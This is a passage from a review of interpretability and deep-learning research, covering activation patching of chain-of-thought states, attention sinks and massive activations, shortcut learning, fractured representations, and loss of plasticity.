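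The flipped answers do not show that the shared features represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements before the removal. Its factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the removal did not make it more honest. Tiwari and colleagues think they removed evidence for truth, but features that merely favour the word "True" could produce the same pattern. Repeating the test with other answer words would help to distinguish the two explanations. The main experiments cover one model, one layer and one task.

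### Activations that rescue a wrong answer

Patching can also test whether a model's written reasoning contains information that its final answer does not reflect. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas copied activations from written-out reasoning into runs that answered directly, using school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. For almost every problem, at least one copied activation led to the right answer, even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

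Each chain of reasoning has many activations to try, so some could succeed by luck. The researchers replaced the successful activations with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the patches still gave the right answer. Most of the successes therefore depended on what the activations contained.

Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the method to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Their linear probes predicted which activations would produce a correct answer when patched in, with an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could have relied on position. When the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, the AUC fell to 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains little of the result. A patch that produced no readable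 answer counted as a failure, so the probes may partly detect whether an activation leads to any answer at all.

The researchers next built a direction for each question from its own successful and failed activations:

d = (average of successful activations) − 0.5 × (average of failed activations)

They rotated the last activation of the direct prompt to point along d without changing its length. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for LLaMA and from 52% to 86% for Qwen, higher than with full written reasoning (69% and 77%). Rotating towards the average of the failed activations reduced accuracy to 9% and 16%.

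Building the direction requires knowing the correct answer, which may explain much of the gain. When the correct answer to a true-or-false question is "True", any activation that pushes the model towards "True" counts as a success, whatever the activation represents. The average of such activations would then also push towards the correct answer. On one true-or-false task, LLaMA scored 96% with the average of successful activations and 7% with the average of failed ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Averaging the directions over all questions in a task did not improve mean accuracy, possibly because the directions partly encode the answers to individual questions, which cancel out when averaged.

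Maths problems fit this explanation less well, because after the rotation the model often wrote a short calculation instead of stating the answer immediately. The averaged direction also raised accuracy on GSM8K, from 9% to 32% for LLaMA and from 20% to 44% for Qwen. Part of this gain may come from a general push to calculate step by step.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used the difference between two average activations instead of a probe's weights because the weights may not point in the direction of the signal. Suppose one number in an activation is s + n, where s is the signal and n is noise, and another is n alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so it gives a large weight to a number that contains no signal. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, the weights had a typical cosine similarity of only 0.30 (LLaMA) or 0.23 (Qwen) with the difference between the averages. Removing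 a probe's weight direction can therefore leave much of the signal in place and disturb unrelated information.

### Redundancy and mechanism

As Barez and colleagues cautioned, removing a property may change nothing because the network holds the same information elsewhere.

Elazar and colleagues found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They removed information about 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, then trained new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, these probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. The later layers could have recovered the information from a nonlinear form that INLP does not remove, or from the special marker tokens around the sentence, which the researchers did not alter. When the words were hidden, the later layers recovered much less after removal from the second layer, and the new probes reached only 33% to 42%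 accuracy.

A network may also use a property before the layer where researchers remove it. Phrase boundaries did not matter in BERT's last layer, but removing them from some middle layers slightly reduced accuracy when words were hidden. To argue that a network does not use a property, researchers would need to remove it at several depths and check that later layers have not recovered it.

An intervention that changes the output shows what the output depends on, but not how the model computed it. Changing the subject's stored grammatical number made BERT choose the wrong verb form, but BERT might have found the subject by analysing the sentence or by taking the first noun. The verb would depend on the same stored number either way.

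Researchers can narrow down the proposed mechanisms by working out what each one predicts for further interventions. In Huang and Chang's network, for example, each object token in the middle layers might contain the finished total. Copying one object from an image of four into an image of one should then change the answer to four, but the answer changed to two. Copying two objects gave three, and copying three never gave four. The unchanged tokens may have diluted the effect, but these results make it unlikely that every token contains the finished total. A full account would have to specify what each object token contributes, how the classification token combines the contributions, and why copying a third object did not change the answer to four.

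## Whether attention sinks and collapsing representations share a cause

Each mechanism discussed so far is specific to one behaviour, such as counting shapes or choosing a verb form. Trained transformers also have odd internal features that appear on almost any input. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether four of these features share a cause.

### Four oddities and how researchers measure them

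Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. From every token's activation, a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j is

α_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q_i·k_l / √d), summed over all tokens l

where d is the number of entries in a key. In a language model, the sum covers only token i and the tokens before it. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds the total to token i's activation. Because the weights always sum to 1, a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. A feed-forward block then processes each token separately and adds its own output.

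An attention sink is a token that draws much of the weight from many other tokens, whatever it means. It is often the first token, which may be only a marker for the start of the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, measure a sink by the average weight that token k receives from all T positions:

sink score = (1/T) Σ α_tk, summed over all positions t

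A layer's sink rate is the share of its heads in which this score is at least 0.3.

Massive activations are a few entries in a token's activation that are a thousand to a million times larger than typical ones. They increase the token's norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

A compression valley is a dip in the number of directions that the activations use. To measure it, researchers stack the activations of all tokens into a matrix with one row per token. The matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … describe how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Each direction's share of the total is p_j = σ_j² / Σσ_i², and the entropy is

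H = −Σ p_j log p_j

The entropy is zero if all rows lie along one direction and highest if every direction has an equal share. In many language models it drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the last layers.

In rank collapse, the activations of different tokens become alike. In 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved that this happens extremely fast in a simplified stack of attention layers without skip connections. Real transformers have these connections, so the proof does not apply to them directly.

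A single token with a very large norm can cause compression without rank collapse. Suppose 101 tokens point in perpendicular directions, and one has a norm of 1,000 while the others have a norm of 1. The large token accounts for 1,000,000 / 1,000,100, or 99.99%, of the total squared norm. The entropy is then close to zero even though no two tokens are alike.

Researchers compute these measures from the activations and attention weights without labels or a trained probe, so a probe's own learning cannot distort the result. But the measures do not show what information the activations contain.

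### The case for massive activations as the cause

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that massive activations on the first token produce both sinks and compression. They ran 7,500 maths problems through six language models with 410 million to about 8 billion parameters. In most of the models, the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. Entropy fell at the same point and the sink rate rose. Layer-to-layer changes in the norm had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy and 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. A single prompt produced a similar pattern in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters.

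They also proved that a massive activation must cause compression. Let M be the squared norm of the first token's activation x₀, and R the sum of the squared norms of all the others. The square of the largest singular value, σ₁², is the greatest total that the rows can reach along any one direction. The total along x₀'s own direction is therefore a lower limit:

σ₁² ≥ M + Σ ‖x_i‖² cos²θ_i = M + αR

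Here θ_i is the angle between token i and the first token, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. All the squared singular values add up to M + R, so

p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1), where c = M/R

If c is 100, one direction accounts for at least 99% of the total even when α is zero. With 100 directions available, the entropy is then at most about 0.15 bits, out of a possible 6.6. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M and LLaMA3 8B, the measured values almost equalled these limits, so the first token's size explains nearly all the compression there.

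The proof does not extend to sinks, because a token's norm alone does not determine how much attention it receives. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues relied on ablation for that link. In LLaMA3 8B, they deleted what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the first token. The token's norm then stayed within twice that of the others, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the sink rate, previously 0.85 to 1.0, dropped to zero. In Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M, massive activations built up in several stages, and the researchers had to delete the contributions at every stage to eliminate the compression.

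This deletion removes everything the block adds to the first token, not only the extreme values, so another part of the block's output could have caused the sink. A more selective test on Pythia 410M capped the largest value at lower and lower limits. Entropy rose and sinks generally weakened, though less predictably. In some models, sinks also remained after the compression had gone. The interventions therefore link the extreme values to compression more consistently than to sinks.

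Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a larger theory on these results, in which early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it while sinks halt the mixing, and late layers refine it into a prediction. They compared accuracy across depth on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the way through the network and then got worse. The accuracy of the models' own answers, read from intermediate layers with the logit lens, hardly improved until about halfway and then rose steeply. A version of the lens with a trained adjustment for each layer gave much the same curve, so a mismatch in format between layers probably does not explain the late rise.

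They suggest that compression helps classification by discarding irrelevant detail. Their only evidence is that the two occur at similar depths. Their own proof shows that a large first token lowers the entropy even if no other token loses detail. Probing the middle layers again after removing the massive activation would test whether compression makes the probes more accurate.

### Sinks without spikes, and spikes without sinks

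Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, agree that massive activations, which they call spikes, contribute to attention sinks in standard models. But they argue that each can occur without the other.

In Llama 2 7B, they traced the spikes to an early feed-forward block in which a few output entries follow roughly

output ≈ λ(s·h)²

where h is the block's input, s is a direction shared by these entries and λ is a very large number. A token whose input lines up with s gets a spike. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention always transforms it in the same fixed way, which turns it towards s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced spikes when placed first. Later blocks add little to these entries until one or more blocks near the end cancel the spike with a value of the opposite sign.

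Normalization connects activation spikes to attention sinks. Most current language models rescale each activation to a standard norm before every block. If we divide (3000, 2, −1) and (3000, −1, 4) by their norms, both become almost exactly (1, 0, 0). Tokens with spikes therefore have nearly the same key, and an attention head can learn queries that match that key.

To test whether sinks depend on this route, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing part of the design or training each time. The table gives some results. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average cross-entropy per token, so lower is better. The sink ratio is the share of heads with a sink.

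| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A bounded function of each entry instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Gates that scale each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

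Extra normalization cut the largest activation by 86% but barely changed the sinks. Training only on predictions with a long preceding text made the largest activation ten times larger, yet most sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues infer that attention heads use sinks to ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. When the model had gates that depend on the current activation and let a head reduce its output directly, it developed few sinks and no large activation spikes.

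These results are compatible with the ablation in LLaMA3 8B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed a spike from a trained model whose heads had already learned to use it. Sun and colleagues changed the design before training, so their models could learn to form sinks in another way. A trained model may therefore need massive activations for its sinks even though transformers in general do not. The two groups disagree about what the overlap means. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe a single mechanism that organises computation across depth, while Sun and colleagues describe a by-product of common design choices.

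The proof about compression suggests that if the enormous activations in the model trained on long contexts occur on one token, its middle layers should have very low entropy even though it has few sinks. The model with extra normalization should have many sinks and a smaller drop in entropy in its middle layers. Measuring entropy in both models would test these predictions and connect the two studies.

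### One layer or several

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one early layer in each of ten models, such as layer 7 in Qwen3-4B and layer 2 in Mistral-7B. When they removed that layer's feed-forward block from Qwen3-4B, a massive activation still appeared in the intermediate layers but faded in deeper ones. When they removed only the normalization before the block, the activation persisted but was much smaller.

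The first of these removals is evidence against a strict single-layer account, as are the several stages in Qwen2 7B and Pythia 410M. The location of the jump is also uncertain for some models. Shi and colleagues place it at layer 6 in Llama 3.1 8B, but deleting the first layer's feed-forward contribution was enough to prevent the jump in the closely related LLaMA3 8B.

Shi and colleagues regard sinks as a consequence of massive activations. To test this, they zeroed the entries of the first token's attention input that the normalization weights amplify most. The attention maps became more balanced, although the sink remained. But their maps also show a sink in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B itself, where attention comes before the feed-forward block that produces the massive activation. They explain that the first token's activation already had a rigid direction by then. If so, a sink can begin before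 the activation becomes extreme, which fits the results of Sun and colleagues better than a simple account in which large activations cause sinks.

Masking a tenth of the entries raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91. The gain is small, and masking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retraining slightly lowered all five reported scores. In control tests, masking the largest entries instead reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, from 80.3% to 49.2%, which is about chance. Random masking reduced it to 56.0%. Once trained, Qwen3-4B depends heavily on its first token's massive activation, whereas the models trained with extra normalization did not need such large values.

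### Sinks that do different work

If sinks do different things in different heads, a search for their cause may group separate phenomena. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heads that use a sink to do nothing from heads that use one to broadcast, although both produce the same bright stripe in an attention map.

A head that does nothing needs a sink with a tiny value. Suppose that a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its weight, and that its output has a norm of at most δ. Then the sink's value v_s must satisfy

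‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the norm of the largest value. If 95% of the weight goes to the sink and the output is zero, the sink's value can be at most about 5% as large as the largest one. A broadcasting head instead gives most of its weight to a value of ordinary size, so it adds nearly the same vector to every token. Adding an identical vector to all tokens leaves the differences between them unchanged. Even a perfect broadcast sink therefore does not by itself cause rank collapse.

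Fesser and colleagues found both do-nothing and broadcasting sinks in vision transformers, including DINOv2. Setting a do-nothing sink's value to zero barely changed the final activations, while giving it an ordinary token's value changed them much more. Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero had a large effect, but replacing it with the sink value from another image had a much smaller one, so these heads seem to add mostly the same vector regardless of the image.

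Gates also affected the two kinds of sink differently. In a vision transformer trained for 50 epochs, they reduced the number of do-nothing sinks from 0.25 per image to none but raised the number of broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. In Sun and colleagues' language model, gates eliminated most sinks of any kind. The models differ too much to compare directly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues assume that language models have do-nothing sinks, but that assumption still needs the same test. Replacing the first token's values in individual heads would show which sinks broadcast.

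### A claim about routing in general

Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, makes the broadest claim of the five studies. He attributes concentrated attention and collapsing representations to any system that mixes items according to how well their contents match, not only to transformers. He starts from the squared distance between a query and a key:

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k + ‖k‖²

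Suppose a head weighted each token by exp(−β‖q − k‖²), where β is a positive constant, so that closer keys got more weight. The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to 1. If all keys have the same norm, ‖k‖² cancels too, leaving ordinary attention. Balasubramanian therefore describes attention as a distance-based method that does not account for the norm of the keys, and predicts that networks will compensate by concentrating their attention and compressing their representations.

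The product q·k depends on the norm of k, since doubling the key doubles the score, so "blind" overstates what the identity proves. Attention lacks only the separate penalty that a distance formula would apply to large keys. The identity also does not prove that training must lead to concentration or collapse, so that prediction depends on experimental evidence.

In nine GPT-2 and Pythia models, the norms of the keys varied in every layer. Eight directions accounted for 57% to 89% of the variation in distances between keys, compared with 16% to 29% for random keys. After Balasubramanian shuffled the keys between positions, eight directions still accounted for 37% to 82%. In Pythia 160M, shuffling lowered the share only from 89% to 82%, so most of that model's apparent collapse did not depend on word order.

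He ran his ablations on other architectures. Mamba, which has no explicit attention, uses a gate to set how strongly each token enters its memory. Freezing the gate at its average removed the concentration. RWKV, another recurrent design, gives less weight to older tokens. Restricting RWKV to the most recent token eliminated concentration, while removing the decay made concentration begin at 17% of the network's depth instead of 50%. These interventions show that routing controls how concentrated the weights are, as expected, since they change the routing directly, but they do not test whether concentrated weights make the representations collapse.

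Experiments on graph attention networks, which route information between the nodes of a graph, come closer to testing whether attention contributes to collapse. On all three datasets, these networks' representations collapsed more than those of matched networks with fixed averaging, which suggests that learned attention contributes to the collapse. But the experiments compared separately trained networks and did not include an ablation within a transformer.

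Another experiment undermines the proposed explanation. Balasubramanian measured a model that uses attention to choose among the outputs of earlier layers, with all keys normalized to the same norm. The missing term ‖k‖² is then constant, so leaving it out doesn't change the attention weights. Yet the top source received 64.3% of the weight on average, compared with 24.5% under equal weighting. The missing term therefore cannot have caused the concentration in that model. Balasubramanian concludes that variation in key norms is only one way to compensate, but still maintains the wider claim about routing.

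### Why a shared cause would not explain a wrong answer

Massive activations would not explain why a model gets a particular question wrong, even if they caused both sinks and compression in every language model. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's activation was almost identical across questions about common sense, maths and logic once the massive activation had formed. A feature that is the same whether the answer is right or wrong cannot account for the difference, although changing it can lower overall accuracy.

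Sinks vary more. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sink strength in the middle and late layers depended on the prompt across 20,000 passages of web text. An attention head that attended to the first token instead of a relevant word could contribute to an error. To show this, researchers would need to compare sinks on closely matched questions that a model answers rightly and wrongly, then redirect the attention and check whether the wrong answers change.

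Norms and entropies cannot identify the favoured answer either. In the logic task described earlier, the margin between YES and NO was m = u·h. If we reflect every final activation along u,

h′ = h − 2((u·h) / (u·u)) u

each margin changes from m to −m, so every YES becomes a NO and every NO a YES. The reflection leaves all the norms and singular values exactly as they were, and therefore the entropy too.

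## Proposals for one explanation of many failures

Other researchers have started from the failures, rather than from internal features such as attention sinks, and looked for a common origin in how networks learn.

### Shortcuts throughout the network

One candidate is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a rule that fails outside its usual data, as when the skin cancer classifier relied on rulers. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues traced many apparent successes of deep networks to such rules, as Freeborn (2026) recounts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. The idea fits the image classifiers that relied on border pixels and the probes that learned the typical phrasing of harmful prompts. A closely related view is that adversarial examples exploit fragile but predictive patterns in the data.

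This explanation attributes the failures to the data but doesn't describe what happens inside the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured which layers are responsible. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 image. The digit was random in the clean training set, but in the skewed set it matched the image's class about 127 times in 128. A ResNet-18 trained on the clean set misclassified 4.3% of clean test images, and one trained on the skewed set misclassified 25.3%.

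To divide this increase of 21 points among the layers, they split the network into six blocks and trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean images and the others from skewed ones. They defined two measures for the early blocks:

encoding = error(all skewed) − error(early clean, later skewed)

forgetting = error(early skewed, later clean) − error(all clean)

Encoding is the damage that disappears if the early blocks never learn from skewed images, and forgetting is the damage that remains when only the later blocks learn from clean ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained each hybrid alongside an ordinary network that supplied the shared blocks at every step, so the blocks could adapt to one another as they normally would.

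No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. The separate contributions of ResNet-18's six blocks add up to 144% of the damage for encoding and only 11% for forgetting, so the blocks must interact. When the researchers extended the early part one block at a time, encoding came before forgetting in all four network types tested. They conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the misleading cue and deep layers mostly forget the useful ones. "Shallow" is relative, since on CelebA, a set of face photographs in which they linked hair colour to gender, the fifth of the six blocks added about 60% of the encoding.

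The last layer accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting when the shortcut was common. By the definition above, training only that layer on clean images would have removed most of the damage. In the ResNet-18 with the digits, about 5 of the 21 points would have remained. The last layer is a linear classifier, so it works much like a linear probe. Most of the information about the object must still have been decodable just before that layer, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for a failure to use it. These networks had also learned to recognise objects on ImageNet before they saw any shortcut, which probably helped to preserve the information about the object.

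These measurements have some practical value. A regression that included them explained 36% to 54% of the variation in how well changing the learning rate in selected blocks reduced the shortcut. It explained at most 7% of the variation for changing the weight penalty. The measurements do not describe how any block detects the digit.

Shortcut learning also does not cover failures that involve no misleading cue. It does not obviously explain why half of Alain and Bengio's network went unused, or why Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every conclusion even though its scores ranked the conclusions well.

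### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose a broader explanation, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if disconnected parts of the network handle the same concept, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other. A network would have both faults if it counted bricks and apples with separate machinery and the kind of object affected its counting. The hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, even when the outputs are perfect.

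Their main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single image. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates x and y and its distance from the centre, d = √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the image. Each hidden unit's activations across all pixels also form an image, so researchers can see everything the unit computes without training a probe.

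One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks that generated them, adding units over time. After many generations, one line of images became a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted this network into an ordinary layered one without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent until it drew nearly the same skull.

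In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists. A unit can create it by computing a function such as e^(−x²), which has the same value at x and −x. Anything later units compute from that value alone is symmetric too. Other units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's units show an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output layer. Changing single weights opened the skull's mouth or closed an eye in the evolved network, but distorted the image in the trained network.

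The trained network might be just as orderly in a different coordinate system, where each meaningful feature is a combination of units. Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing the weights in random directions, a method that does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and the contrast remained. Networks with only ReLU units were also disorganised.

Kumar and colleagues judged the contrast by eye and examined only three images in depth. The two kinds of network also differ in more than the use of gradient descent. The Picbreeder networks grew gradually, under the guidance of people who weren't aiming for a skull. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a fixed target matters most, because Woolley and Stanley ran the same type of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as targets in 2011 and obtained much larger networks. The skull experiment also can't show that the disorder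 harms performance on new inputs, because the trained network learned from every pixel in the image.

Test scores do not reveal the difference between the two skull networks. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations more generally as equivalent to good ones under observation but different under intervention. Changing the weights is one such intervention.

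The evidence from large models is weaker. In three trials of each, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues take such contrasts as hints that a model uses separate mechanisms for the same task. But a single shared mechanism would also fail if it received worse input in one case, and replacing words in a sentence is harder because it conflicts with the model's tendency to write grammatically.

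They add that the fracture may remain after the errors have disappeared. This is possible, but it means good behaviour can never refute the hypothesis. Studies of internal computation provide a better test. Kumar and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules that each cover a limited range of numbers, instead of one general algorithm.

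Later work has tried to produce more orderly networks. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) aims to learn an additional training loss that rewards the kind of regular patterns found in Picbreeder's hidden units. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines the claim that orderly networks are better at continual learning, using Picbreeder networks in some experiments. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones. Neither paper settles whether large language models are fractured.

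### Patchwork understanding

Freeborn gives a philosophical account of the same pattern, in which a system understands a property if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, connects reliably to its subject and supports good predictions. Deep networks often meet this standard, but according to his Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, they tend to do so with a patchwork of rules that each work locally.

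He gives three reasons. A flexible network has many patchwork solutions available. Gradient descent improves the network in small steps, so it may reach a patchwork solution before it reaches a general rule. Once the loss is low, training does little to push the network to reorganise.

Freeborn shows that patchwork is not inevitable, using a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. He trained it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of these right but failed on the rest, so it had mostly memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to almost 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. By then, a few regular wave patterns accounted for most of its scores, as one would expect if the scores depended on the sum of the two numbers. Freeborn attributes the change partly to weight decay, a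 penalty on large weights that favours simpler solutions, and partly to the task, which has a simple rule.

He also connects fracturing to the mathematics of ReLU networks. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each:

f(x) = A_k x + b_k for every input x in region k

A small change that moves an input across a boundary can therefore change how the network treats it. But every ReLU network has such boundaries, so they cannot explain why some networks are more fractured than others. In another of Freeborn's examples, a ReLU network learned a formula for the surface of a ring from the formula's values at individual points. The surface it produced was made of flat pieces, but it was connected and had exactly one hole.

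If most networks are patchworks, they may be impossible to explain in Philip Kitcher's demanding sense, in which an explanation derives many facts from a few reusable patterns of argument. Prasetya argued in 2022 that neural networks resist explanation in this sense because each trained network needs its own enormously complicated derivation. Erasmus and Brunet replied the same year that an explanation can be less unifying than Newton's mechanics and still explain. Freeborn agrees with Prasetya about typical networks, and with Erasmus and Brunet that some networks learn simple, general structures.

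The reply by Erasmus and Brunet matters for probe studies because it allows a detailed account of one network to be a real explanation, even if it does not transfer to another network. Freeborn's hypothesis describes a tendency but does not provide a measure of how fractured a network is. It also does not predict which tasks will produce a patchwork, beyond saying that simple rules and pressure towards simplicity help.

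### A mechanics of learning

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about general laws in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a theory of how training moves a network's weights, comparable to the physics of moving objects, and call it learning mechanics. They see evidence for it in five areas of research: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws relating performance to scale, methods for separating the effects of training settings, and behaviour that recurs across many systems.

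To meet their standard of progress, the theory should start from the basic description of training and make quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments confirm. It should cover the training process, internal representations, final weights and performance together, while leaving out most of the detail. They consider this feasible because researchers know the update rule and can record every weight and activation. The difficulty, in their view, is the complexity of the interactions.

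Deep linear networks, one of their examples of a solvable setting, illustrate how such a theory can explain a failure. These networks leave out the nonlinear step. In the simplest case, each of n layers has a single weight, and the output for the input 1 is the product w₁w₂…wₙ. If the correct output is also 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the first weight is

(w₁w₂…wₙ − 1) · w₂w₃…wₙ

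With ten layers and every weight starting at 0.1, the gradient for each weight is about −0.000000001, so gradient descent hardly changes the weights. The architecture, starting weights and update rule are therefore enough to predict that training will stall, without running it.

This programme most directly addresses failures of training, such as when a network is too deep to train or a step size is unstable. It is less informative about individual errors, because a law for average performance would not explain why a model prefers "yes" to "no" on a particular set of questions. Simon and colleagues seek a theory of coarse, average quantities and leave specific internal mechanisms to interpretability research, which they compare to biology. They also expect their theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network could be one of these.

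### Loss of plasticity

A network trained on a sequence of tasks may gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a network as having lost plasticity if it can no longer reduce its loss as effectively as a network with fresh random weights. This failure is fairly narrow and directly measurable, so a single cause should be easier to find for it than for pathologies in general.

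Earlier searches for a single explanation were unsuccessful. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several possible causes, including the size of the weights and the number of units stuck at an extreme value. For each one, the researchers could construct some learning problems where it rose as plasticity fell and others where it rose along with plasticity. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) reports that inactive neurons, shrinking updates and other earlier explanations could not explain the loss of plasticity in every setting, and proposes an explanation based on the curvature of the loss function.

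Lyle and colleagues separated several mechanisms, one of which is a shift in the inputs to a unit's nonlinear function. A ReLU unit that receives only negative inputs is "dead". It always outputs zero, and it may stay dead because no gradient passes through it. A unit that receives only positive inputs passes them on unchanged. Lyle and colleagues call this a "zombie" unit because it still transmits gradients but no longer adds any nonlinearity. In one experiment, they trained a network to memorise random labels and then reshuffled the labels. The first updates after the reshuffle reduced the network's confidence in the old labels and often pushed a unit's inputs in the same direction for every image, which produced many dead units.

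Another mechanism is weight growth, which tends to make the loss more sensitive to small changes and can make parts of the network respond less to each update.

Large target values can also cause the problem, even if the task never changes during initial training. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to output random numbers plus a constant and then gave them new numbers to learn. The larger the constant had been, the worse the networks learned the new numbers. Further analysis suggests that the network represents the constant along one direction in its activations, and that the component along that direction becomes so large that it dominates the rest.

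These mechanisms count as independent because blocking one does not stop the others. Replacing ReLU with a function that never goes completely flat prevents dead units, but networks that used one still lost plasticity. Layer normalization, which rescales the numbers entering the units, reduced the damage from large targets but did not eliminate it. Combining layer normalization with a penalty on large weights worked best on the classification tasks, and accuracy tended to improve over a sequence of 20 tasks. However, the weight penalty interfered with reinforcement learning.

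There is also some evidence for unity in the same study. Lyle and colleagues suggest that shifts in the units' inputs underlie several of the mechanisms, and they found that networks which had lost plasticity for different reasons ended up in a similar state. They measured this with a matrix that compares the gradients of the network's output for each pair of inputs:

K_ij = ∇f(x_i) · ∇f(x_j)

A small training step changes the output for input i by roughly −η Σ K_ij r_j, summed over all inputs j, where η is the step size and r_j is the current error on input j. If every entry of K equals c, every output changes by the same amount, −ηc Σ r_j. If the network's output is 1 too high on one input and 1 too low on another, the two errors cancel in the sum and the step corrects neither.

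In three networks that had lost plasticity, this matrix's off-diagonal entries nearly fit such a simple pattern. The comparison used only a few networks and 64 inputs at a time, but it suggests how different causes can produce the same symptom.

*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) questions how general plasticity loss is. It points out that earlier studies switched tasks abruptly, and reports that the loss is less of a problem when the change is gradual. Lyle and colleagues had similarly found that replacing 1% of the random labels at a time did little harm, while replacing larger shares did much more.

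### Why probe findings have not added up

Probe studies have produced many findings about particular networks, but these have not combined into a general explanation. One reason is that researchers have to choose in advance which property to probe for. Freeborn discusses a language model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or the board. Nonlinear probes recovered the contents of the squares with an error of about 2% when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Linear probes of the same activations also became accurate once another researcher changed the labels to "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move.

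The Othello model also uses this information. When researchers changed its activations so that a probe's output matched a different board, its predicted moves changed to suit that board, even if the position could never occur in a game. Yet Kumar and colleagues cite a later analysis that found the model updates its representation of the board using many local rules, such as one for a move to A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. Probing for the board and intervening on it could both succeed without revealing these rules.

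The same symptom can also have several causes. When a language model answers wrongly but a probe finds the right answer, the model's scores may be offset, its output step may not use the signal, or the probe may have finished the calculation itself. Researchers cannot identify the mechanism by collecting more examples unless they also distinguish between these cases. The dispute over attention sinks has a similar difficulty, since models can form sinks in more than one way.

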